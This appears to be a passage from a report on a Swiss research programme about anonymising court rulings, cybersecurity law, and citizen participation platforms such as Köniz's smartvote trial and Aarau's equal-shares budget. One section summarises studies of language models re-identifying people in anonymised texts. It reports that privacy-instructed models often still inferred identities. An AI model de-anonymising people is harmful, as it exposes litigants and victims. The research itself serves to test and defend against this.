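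Transparency and privacy are both human rights, as Andreas Zünd, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, set out at the project's closing conference in Bern on 21 June 2024. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires public hearings and publicly pronounced judgments. *Transparenz und Privatsphäre* (Zünd, 2024) explains that these requirements protect people from secret justice. A court may close a hearing to protect someone's private life, but it must still make the judgment public, although states have some freedom over the form of publication. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Latvia in a case about the dismissal of a union leader who had raised concerns about aviation safety. Latvian judges had heard the dispute behind closed doors and had not pronounced the judgment publicly.

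Article 8 protects private life, including data from which others can identify a person indirectly. Deleting a name is therefore not always enough, because someone with a rare illness in a small village may still be identifiable. Data that are already public can also keep some protection. National authorities have discretion in weighing the two rights, but any disclosure must serve an overriding interest and go no further than necessary.

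Swiss law requires the Federal Supreme Court, the country's highest court, to publish its rulings in anonymised form as a rule. According to the case law reproduced in Omnilex's *public exclusion in arbitral appeals before the federal court*, a ruling must stay understandable even if people familiar with the case can recognise the parties. The court accepts this risk, which almost every published ruling carries, because it reasons that transparent justice would otherwise be impossible. That reasoning made good sense when only people such as neighbours and colleagues could recognise the parties, but it is less reassuring if software allows strangers to do so too.

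#### What courts publish and what experts think

Magda Chodup, a doctoral student of Lienhard's, compared surveys of Swiss courts from 2012, 2017 and 2022. *Publikation von Gerichtsurteilen im Spannungsfeld zwischen Transparenz und Geheimhaltungsinteressen* (Chodup, 2024) reported that the number of cantons publishing all their rulings on the substance of a case had risen from six to 12. The other 14 choose the most important ones, and only ten cantons publish rulings by courts of first instance. All cantons anonymise what they publish, about half of them using software. In most cantons the courts choose which rulings the public sees, so publication is a limited check on judges.

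Chodup also compared Switzerland with other countries, where she found no binding guidelines on anonymisation, which she linked to judicial independence. A common approach was for judges to leave out unnecessary personal details when writing a ruling. This seems the most promising remedy, because omitted details need no masking, and Chodup noted that a ruling written this way can still be understandable.

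The team also wanted to know why courts should anonymise rulings, apart from the legal requirement. *Anonymisierung von Urteilen* (Kettiger, 2024) described a survey from the summer of 2023 with 52 respondents, 18 of them court staff. Twenty respondents had anonymised rulings themselves. Of the 19 who regularly dealt with data protection at work, only ten had ever dealt with the anonymisation of rulings. Eleven outsiders, including a judge, two journalists, two data protection officers and an ethicist, discussed the results with the researchers for half a day in October 2023.

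The workshop participants said that publication should not serve to shame people publicly, and that anonymity protects access to justice, presumably because some people would not sue if everyone could read about it. They also asked whether lawyers need anonymity so that people with unpopular cases can still find one. Kettiger provisionally concluded from the survey, the workshop and a literature review that the underlying reason for anonymising is the vulnerability of the people affected.

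If that is right, courts should protect a child or a victim of violence more than a large company, whereas Swiss courts now generally mask the names of both. However, someone would have to judge each person's vulnerability, which takes time and may itself require private information. Kettiger's evidence also comes from specialists, and litigants or newspaper readers might see the matter differently. The Research Center for Digital Sustainability had also announced a study of the public's attitude.

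Researchers on a newer European project question whether the issue should be framed as a choice between privacy and openness. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, they argue that anonymisation also changes how judges, journalists and citizens behave, which affects consistency and accountability.

#### Can language models identify the parties?

Swiss lawyers were worried about re-identification (working out who an anonymised text is about) before the project began. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reports that researchers in Zurich identified the companies and medicines in 84% of the rulings they studied, in less than an hour. The figure does not carry over to private individuals, because these were pharmaceutical companies, about which a lot of public information exists.

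In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Alex Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Joel Niklaus tested whether language models could identify individuals in 7,673 anonymised rulings that the Federal Supreme Court had issued in 2019. The court checked the guesses, since only it knew the names. Two models identified the same single person, and the others identified nobody. The researchers then took seven rulings in which people had already identified someone, and gave the models hand-gathered background material. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got at least part of the name right in five cases, but the full name in only one. It failed on the two cases that people had found easiest.

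Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases for now, but would grow as models improved. At the closing conference, Nyffenegger similarly said in *Anonymität in Gefahr?* that anonymity was "not (yet)" in danger.

The result of one in 7,673 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody knows how many of those people could have been identified at all. The low score may reflect hard cases as much as weak models. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it consistently declined to guess, which they thought might reflect OpenAI's privacy training. On Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, whose subjects are much better known than most litigants, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right 71% of the time.

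*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the Swiss study as showing a low current risk, but later evidence makes this hard to rely on. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 configurations of newer models, with and without web search, on anonymised interview transcripts. Even after masking, at least one configuration identified the speaker in 85% of a sample. Models instructed to respect privacy did not name people but often still worked out who they were, so a refusal like GPT-4's may offer little protection. The study used interviews rather than rulings, and the 85% counts a success by any one of several systems. Still, a court deciding what to publish in 2026 should not rely on how models performed in 2023.

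Nyffenegger and colleagues advise courts to test anonymised rulings regularly before publication, much as companies hire experts to attack their own computer systems. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) makes a similar proposal for sensitive documents in general. The Swiss researchers acknowledge that courts may lack the skilled staff such tests require. Later models can also identify people in a ruling that passed the test, and by then the ruling will already be online.

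#### Better software and the problem of copies

The same technology helps courts anonymise rulings. Brunner (2024), who heads the Federal Supreme Court's IT department, described in *NLP am Bundesgericht* how the court trained a model on 115,000 rulings, each with and without names. The model suggests what to mask and a person decides. In earlier work, the Bern researchers had raised the share of relevant passages that the court's software finds from 83% to 93%. Staff have to find the rest.

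If the people anonymising a ruling overlook something, the court is the obvious party to hold responsible, and Nyffenegger and colleagues cite a legal scholar who suggests that the state could be liable even for non-financial harm. But the court cannot easily undo the mistake, because other databases republish its rulings. *Anonymisierung von Urteilen in Sekundärdatenbanken* (Grob, 2024) examines the legal limits on these databases, which are useful because Swiss courts publish in uncoordinated ways that make case law hard to search. *Anonymisierungsfragen aus der Sicht der Anwender* (Erbguth, 2024) explains that one of them, entscheidsuche.ch, collects updates every day and lets users download its entire stock. More than 99% of its rulings come from official websites already anonymised, so the quality of the anonymisation depends mostly on the courts. When a court corrects a ruling, the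 old version may remain on the computers of many people who downloaded it.

The project had also promised general guidelines for courts and an online platform for testing their rulings. The researchers did publish their test code and most of their data, which a court with technical staff could use. *Einleitung und Übersicht* (Lienhard and Stürmer 2024), presented at the closing conference, still listed the guidelines among the project's aims.

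### Cybersecurity when the law is slower than technology

A badly anonymised ruling at least has a court behind it. After a cyberattack it is often less clear who had a duty to prevent the damage. Markus Christen of the University of Zurich led the module's project on this question from 2021 to 2024, with David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle and Sylvain Métille of the University of Lausanne. Digital Society Initiative's *Cybersecurity governance framework*, a summary by Christen's research centre in Zurich, gives three goals:

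1. To find out where Switzerland needs new rules because technology changes faster than legislation.
2. To survey cybersecurity professionals and operators of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity and water, in support of the national cybersecurity strategy.
3. To turn the results into recommendations for lawmakers and ethical guidelines for professionals.

The national strategy makes the first goal harder to reach. According to the Digital Society Initiative's *Promoting trust in cybersecurity through ethics and law*, the strategy leaves protection largely to decentralised measures and partnerships with business, and the state plays only a subsidiary role. This can allow quick reactions, but it also makes it easy for everyone to assume that someone else is in charge.

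In the interviews and surveys, experts expected more regulation of prevention but wanted more legal freedom for people responding to an attack, especially on critical infrastructure. The Digital Society Initiative gives no sample sizes. A further survey, on how people make decisions during an incident, was still under way in June 2024. The answers show what practitioners want, and practitioners have an interest in keeping lawyers from questioning their decisions afterwards. The surveys cannot show whether stricter rules would prevent attacks.

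The two wishes are compatible in principle, because an operator can have strict duties before an attack and wide discretion during it. But to be accountable for how it used that discretion, the operator would have to record its decisions and justify them afterwards.

The legal work, which included two dissertations, found significant gaps in Swiss law. The team's recommendations mainly concern the Information Security Act and its ordinance. Parliament should define "critical infrastructure" more precisely and apply the Act's minimum security requirements more widely. It should also make those requirements stricter and impose additional duties on IT services, particularly firms that sell digital security.

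A hypothetical case shows what each recommendation would change. Suppose criminals break into an IT company and, through it, shut down a hospital and a small waterworks. Under a vague definition, the waterworks may have assumed that the requirements did not apply to it. If the requirements applied but were weak, the waterworks may have met them and still been easy to attack. If the law binds only the operators, the IT company had no comparable duty. The third recommendation seems especially important because many operators depend on the same few suppliers and can hardly inspect them.

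Christen's team favoured minimum requirements for all critical infrastructures, which the Digital Society Initiative's *Four steps for a value-orientated cybersecurity culture* describes as the best way to reach a common level of protection. A uniform minimum would burden the waterworks more than a large power company. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, the team presented its findings to politicians in the Federal Palace, the seat of parliament. The results also fed into consultations on the national strategy, a new duty to report cyber incidents, and protection against ransomware, software that blocks access to a victim's data until the victim pays. This is evidence that policymakers listened to the team, but not that parliament adopted its proposals.

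The ethical guidelines are for organisations that face difficult and urgent cyber threats, particularly computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks. The University of Zurich and the University of Lausanne developed them with support from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. In the invented case, the IT company might have enough engineers to restore only one customer at a time. It would then have to weigh the hospital, which seems the obvious choice but has a backup system, against the waterworks, which has none. The researchers advise settling such ethical and legal questions early, so that they do not delay decisions during an attack.

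## Citizen participation, online platforms and the media

A group of citizens that helps to make policy owes an explanation to everybody else, most of whom never heard the discussion. Two of the module's projects had to deal with this problem because they gave citizens political work that parties, officials or experts normally do. The political scientist Marc Bühlmann led one at the University of Bern, with Marlène Gerber and Anja Heidelberger (SNSF grant 187496). Regula Hänggli, a communication scholar at the University of Fribourg, led the other, with Evangelos Pournaras of the University of Leeds and Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich (grant 187249).

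### When a few citizens may guide everyone

A procedure is democratically legitimate if people have good reason to accept its results even when they disagree with them. In their research plan, Bühlmann and colleagues take up the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to letting a group that has discussed a question make policy on it. After days of discussion, the group's members know why they preferred one option to another, but everyone else has to live with a decision whose reasons they cannot follow. Even a perfectly representative group would have this problem, because discussion changes people's minds, and the participants may no longer think like the people they represent.

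Taking away the group's power doesn't help much either. Authorities can then pick the suggestions they like and ignore the others, and citizens may well conclude that the exercise was for show.

The Bern team answered that participants should inform voters, not decide for them. It took as its model a procedure in the US state of Oregon, where about two dozen citizens spend four or five days questioning supporters and opponents of a ballot measure, then write a one-page statement that is sent to every registered voter. The team planned to publish the participants' reasons along with their opinions so that others could follow their reasoning. Every voter would remain free to ignore the result.

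This is a good answer for a written guide, which contains the reasons, but a weaker one for the team's other product, a questionnaire for smartvote. This Swiss website compares voters' answers to political questions with those of candidates and recommends the closest match. Suppose a voter agrees with one candidate only on the environment and with another only on taxes. The website recommends the first candidate if the questionnaire has eight questions on the environment and four on taxes, and the second if the numbers are reversed. The voter can ignore the recommendation, but can hardly tell how different questions would have changed it.

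### The plan for the Demokratiefabrik

The team planned to test both products on an online platform, later called the Demokratiefabrik ("democracy factory"). For the guide, a polling company would recruit 1,250 people before a national vote. A random 20% would form a control group, and the rest would spend up to three weeks collecting, improving and rating arguments. Participants would receive 10, 30 or 50 francs at random, so the researchers could see whether money made people more active. Four surveys would track changes in opinion, the last a few days after the vote.

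For the questionnaire, the team planned to invite 7,500 to 10,000 people from the electoral register of a small or medium-sized city and expected about 12% to take part. The study would have no control group. Politools, the non-profit association behind smartvote, would edit the questions and send them to the candidates.

The plan was distinctive in using lotteries to run the platform. On sites such as Wikipedia, a small and unrepresentative group tends to do most of the editing. The Bern team therefore wanted software to pick participants at random to make decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed change.

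### The questionnaire in Köniz

The local election was held in Köniz, a municipality of 43,000 people, in September 2021. Gianola, Gerber and Wyss (2021), in *Ergebnisbericht zur Könizer Demokratiefabrik 2021*, identify Köniz as one of the Bern project's two case studies. A trial in Lenzburg the same year is easy to confuse with the one in Köniz, because citizens there also helped to write a smartvote questionnaire and Politools was again a partner. But *Participatory smartvote Lenzburg* describes a separate project by the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), with workshops as well as an online platform, and does not mention NRP 77.

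The platform was open from 14 June to 4 July 2021. Participants appeared under the names of Swiss mountains and could write at most ten comments and submit three proposals a day. Ten randomly chosen participants reviewed each proposal, which stayed on the platform if a majority approved it.

*Empowering local citizens* (Gianola, Wyss and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,079 of the 9,000 people invited took part, the 12% the team had predicted. About 54% of participants reviewed at least one proposal, 19% wrote a comment and 10% proposed a new question or a change to an existing one. Around 40% only read and rated, compared with about two thirds in many online forums.

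Local parties contributed 40 questions before the platform opened. Citizens then submitted 165, of which 100 passed review. Citizens chose the 52 questions in the final questionnaire, 32 from citizens and 20 from parties. That was half of the parties' questions, but only about a third of the citizens' questions that had passed review.

The random invitations did not produce a representative group. People over 75 made up 13% of those invited but less than 5% of participants, and people from rural areas were less likely to join. About 45% of participants placed themselves on the political left and only 11% on the right. The right-wing Swiss People's Party won 15.3% of the vote in the local election, but 6.5% of participants named it as their favourite party. Participants were also more educated and more interested in politics than respondents to a national survey from the same month.

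Gerber (2024), in *Mehr demokratische Mitsprache dank Digitalisierung*, noted that the citizens had favoured new questions close to everyday life over those that politicians were already debating, and that many of their questions were "green". This may be because the people of Köniz care more about the environment than their parties do, or because the participants were not representative of the population. The original plan was to correct for such an imbalance by weighting the ratings so that the concerns of under-represented groups would count for more, but the 2023 article does not mention any weighting.

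Among those who took part, the usual groups did not dominate. Women contributed about as much as men, and people with lower trust in local politics contributed more than others. Gianola and colleagues suggest that such platforms could give disenchanted citizens a voice. The evidence for this is limited because few disenchanted people took part. About 85% of participants were satisfied with Swiss democracy, and only 16% said they did not trust the local executive.

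In the follow-up survey, 96% called the exercise meaningful and 78% said they would take part again. But only 425 people answered, and those who had lost interest were probably the least likely to reply.

### The guide to the climate law

The guide came later than planned, in March and April 2023, before the national vote on a climate law. According to Gerber, more than 1,000 people took part, drawn at random from a polling company's panel of voters in German-speaking Switzerland.

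The finished two-page guide, Demokratiefabrik (2023), contains six arguments for the law and six against. Each set of six combines the three arguments that the law's supporters rated highest with the three that its opponents rated highest. Readers can therefore see which objections supporters took seriously, such as the complaint that the law did too little to reduce energy consumption. Opponents gave their highest rating to the argument that the country should invest in research instead of bans. According to a note below this argument, supporters pointed out that the law contained no bans, and opponents replied that bans would surely follow. This partly answers Lafont's objection, since outsiders can follow at least part of the discussion.

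In Gerber's preliminary results, participants described the opposing camp in less negative words than the control group did. Adding game elements to the platform led to more and better contributions, though mainly from people who were already highly motivated. The reply to Lafont, however, depends on the guide's readers. To support it, a test would have to show that voters who received the guide understood the arguments better than those who did not, and Gerber reported no such comparison.

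There was also a legal reason for these citizens' modest role. BFH's *Digitale Demokratie* (2024) points out that projects like the Demokratiefabrik soon reach constitutional limits, because connecting them to official procedures requires a legal basis.

### Letting citizens spend public money in Aarau

Hänggli's project let citizens make an actual decision. Its main test was "City Idea", a participatory budget in the town of Aarau in 2023, in which residents proposed projects and voted on which of them the public should pay for. Hänggli, Pournaras and Helbing had argued in an earlier paper, *Human-centered Democratic Innovations with Digital and Participatory Elements*, that such procedures should be judged by whether they are good for people, for example by creating legitimacy and connection.

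Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe and evaluate the process, which they helped design, in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*. The budget was 55,000 francs. Citizens proposed 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot after a round of elimination and merging. Each voter had ten points to distribute over at least three projects. Online voting drew 1,703 people, including foreigners and teenagers, and 17 projects won. If the town had funded the projects with the most votes until the money ran out, only seven would have won.

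#### The method of equal shares

The difference comes from the counting rule, the method of equal shares. It treats the budget as if it belonged to the voters in equal parts:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, work out what each supporter would pay if the supporters split the cost. Anyone who has too little left pays what they have, and the others make up the difference.
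3. Fund the project that costs its supporters least per person, and deduct the payments from their shares.
4. Repeat until no remaining project has supporters who can afford it.

For example, nine voters might each have 10 francs to spend on projects A, B, C and D, which cost 30 francs each. Six voters support A, B and C, and the other three support only D. Funding the projects with the most votes spends all 90 francs on A, B and C, which have six votes each. The three supporters of D get nothing, although they are a third of the voters.

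Under equal shares, A, B and C would each cost their six supporters 5 francs per person, and D would cost its three supporters 10. One of the cheaper three goes first, here A:

| Step | Project funded | Left to each of the six | Left to each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 10 francs | 10 francs |
| 1 | A | 5 francs | 10 francs |
| 2 | B | 0 francs | 10 francs |
| 3 | D | 0 francs | 0 francs |

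The six voters have no money left for C, so D wins the last place, and two thirds of the voters have decided how two thirds of the money is spent.

The old rule can also be defended. With A, B and C, six people each get three projects they wanted, which makes 18 fulfilled wishes, compared with 15 for A, B and D. Someone who wants to fulfil as many wishes as possible should count votes, while someone who thinks every voter has an equal claim on the budget should choose equal shares. The choice depends on a view about justice, as it does with the fairness criteria for hiring.

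When voters distribute points instead of ticking projects, supporters pay in proportion to the points they gave, and the project with the lowest price per point is selected first. Project costs rarely add up to the exact budget. The usual remedy, which Aarau adopted, is to increase each voter's imaginary share slightly and recalculate, stopping before the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. Any money left goes to the most popular projects it can pay for.

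The clearest loser in Aarau was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project. About 34% of voters supported it, but it would have cost 40% of the budget. Even if its supporters had spent their entire original shares on it, they could not have paid for it. Cheaper projects won in place of this one and another expensive favourite. Together, the cheaper projects appealed to 75% of voters, compared with 50% for the two that lost. Five districts also got more projects than they would have under the old rule, and none got fewer.

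Towns elsewhere had similar results. In the Polish town of Świecie, equal shares funded 17 of 22 projects in 2023, while counting votes would have funded nine. Pournaras and colleagues measure how well a result represents a voter by how much of that voter's support went to winning projects. Their measure favours many small projects over one large one, such as five benches over an expensive playground, even if the town needs the playground more.

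#### Do people accept a rule they find hard to follow?

Equal shares is harder to explain than counting votes, and an election rule that people don't understand could damage trust. In the survey after the vote, 53% understood how the method calculates the winners. Support for it was nevertheless strong. Before the vote, 54% preferred equal shares and 45% considered it the fairer method. Afterwards, 80% preferred it and 89% considered it fairer. Explaining the rule added only about five percentage points to the shift, so people seem to have judged the method mainly by its results. Even supporters of the wild bees project, which lost under equal shares, tended to prefer the method. This is good evidence of legitimacy, because losers have more reason than winners to reject a result.

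These figures probably overstate the change. Before the vote, people judged a simple invented example. Afterwards, they judged the real result in their own town, where one method produced 17 winners and the other seven, so they may have been reacting to the number of winners. Respondents to the second survey had also volunteered for it, and the researchers could link only a few hundred people's answers across the two surveys. Only 41% of respondents considered it fair that popular projects may not get funded, which is the method's main drawback.

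Pournaras and colleagues also say that democratic values such as altruism and willingness to compromise causally explain why people switched to equal shares. They trained a model to predict who would switch and then checked which traits helped the prediction. This method can show that altruistic people switched more often, but not that altruism made them switch.

#### The people who did not vote

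The method of equal shares gives everyone the same power, provided they vote. The 1,330 voters who lived in Aarau were about 6% of the town's 22,593 inhabitants. More than a fifth of all voters lived elsewhere and had some other connection to the town, such as a job. In a survey of 296 people who had not voted, the most common reasons were lack of time, forgetting and lack of information. Better publicity, unlike a different counting rule, might reach some of them.

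The researchers compare Aarau favourably with Zurich, which held a similar vote in 2021 with a conventional counting rule and about ten times the budget. Only 1,804 people voted in Zurich, although it is about 19 times as large as Aarau. The two cities differed in too many ways for this to be evidence about the counting rule. Aarau distributed 10,000 flyers and ran an information campaign, and people may care more about projects in a small town.

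Participation was somewhat higher in Köniz, at 12% of those invited. Because the invitations were random, no party or association could flood the platform with its own members, but people still decided for themselves whether to accept. The low turnout in Aarau seems tolerable for distributing 55,000 francs, since every resident old enough could vote and the projects were small. It would be a serious objection to distributing a town's whole budget this way.

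By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 winning projects were complete, five had received more time and three had failed, mainly because of problems with feasibility and cost.

### The programme's conclusions on participation and the media

In its summary of the programme's results, the SNSF concluded that digital tools can strengthen citizen participation and make democratic processes more trustworthy, "for example in voting or the use of tax revenue". The SNSF does not name any projects, but the tax revenue example fits Aarau, and the voting example could refer to either team. The evidence for participation is fairly good, since more than 2,000 people worked on the two Demokratiefabrik products and 1,703 voted in Aarau.

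The surveys measured whether people liked a procedure, which does not show whether it deserved their trust. The technical design in Aarau provides better evidence of trustworthiness. The software was open-source, and the town generated a code for each voter from their social security number, so the system could check eligibility without exposing voters' identities. Both features are part of the fair and transparent framework that the SNSF said digital participation requires.

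The conclusions on the media are harder to assess. Journalism was one of the two gaps that led to the second call for the ethics module. In that call, the SNSF asked how digital technology enables new business models for the media, how to maintain professional ethics and accountability, what powerful new platforms mean for the Swiss market, and how to encourage alternatives to them. The projects were due to start between September and December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared.

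According to the SNSF's summary of the programme, independent media structures, responsible use of AI in journalism and stronger civic education in schools can make an important contribution to democracy. The summary does not attribute any of the three to a particular project, leader or finding. Swissinfo made a stronger claim about the media, reporting that democracy "needs a stronger, independent media landscape". The SNSF's more cautious wording is safer until it is clear which studies support the claim.

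"Independent" could mean independent of the state, of advertisers or of the platforms through which people find the news, and each calls for different policies. Public subsidies might free a newspaper from advertisers but make it depend on the government. "Responsible use" of AI is equally vague. It might require an editor to check every automated article, or only a label telling readers that software wrote it, which would not correct a false report.

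The Köniz trial offers some indirect support for civic education. Its participants were unusually interested in politics and well educated, so getting more pupils interested in politics at school might widen participation later. But neither this trial nor the Aarau vote tested any teaching, and interest in politics may depend more on families than on schools.

The SNSF's summary contains no finding on the regulation of online platforms, and neither the summary nor the second call mentions a project on the subject. The programme may still have funded one, since the call invited research on new legal frameworks for digital services. The fairness team's study of online advertising examined platforms, but not how they shape political debate.
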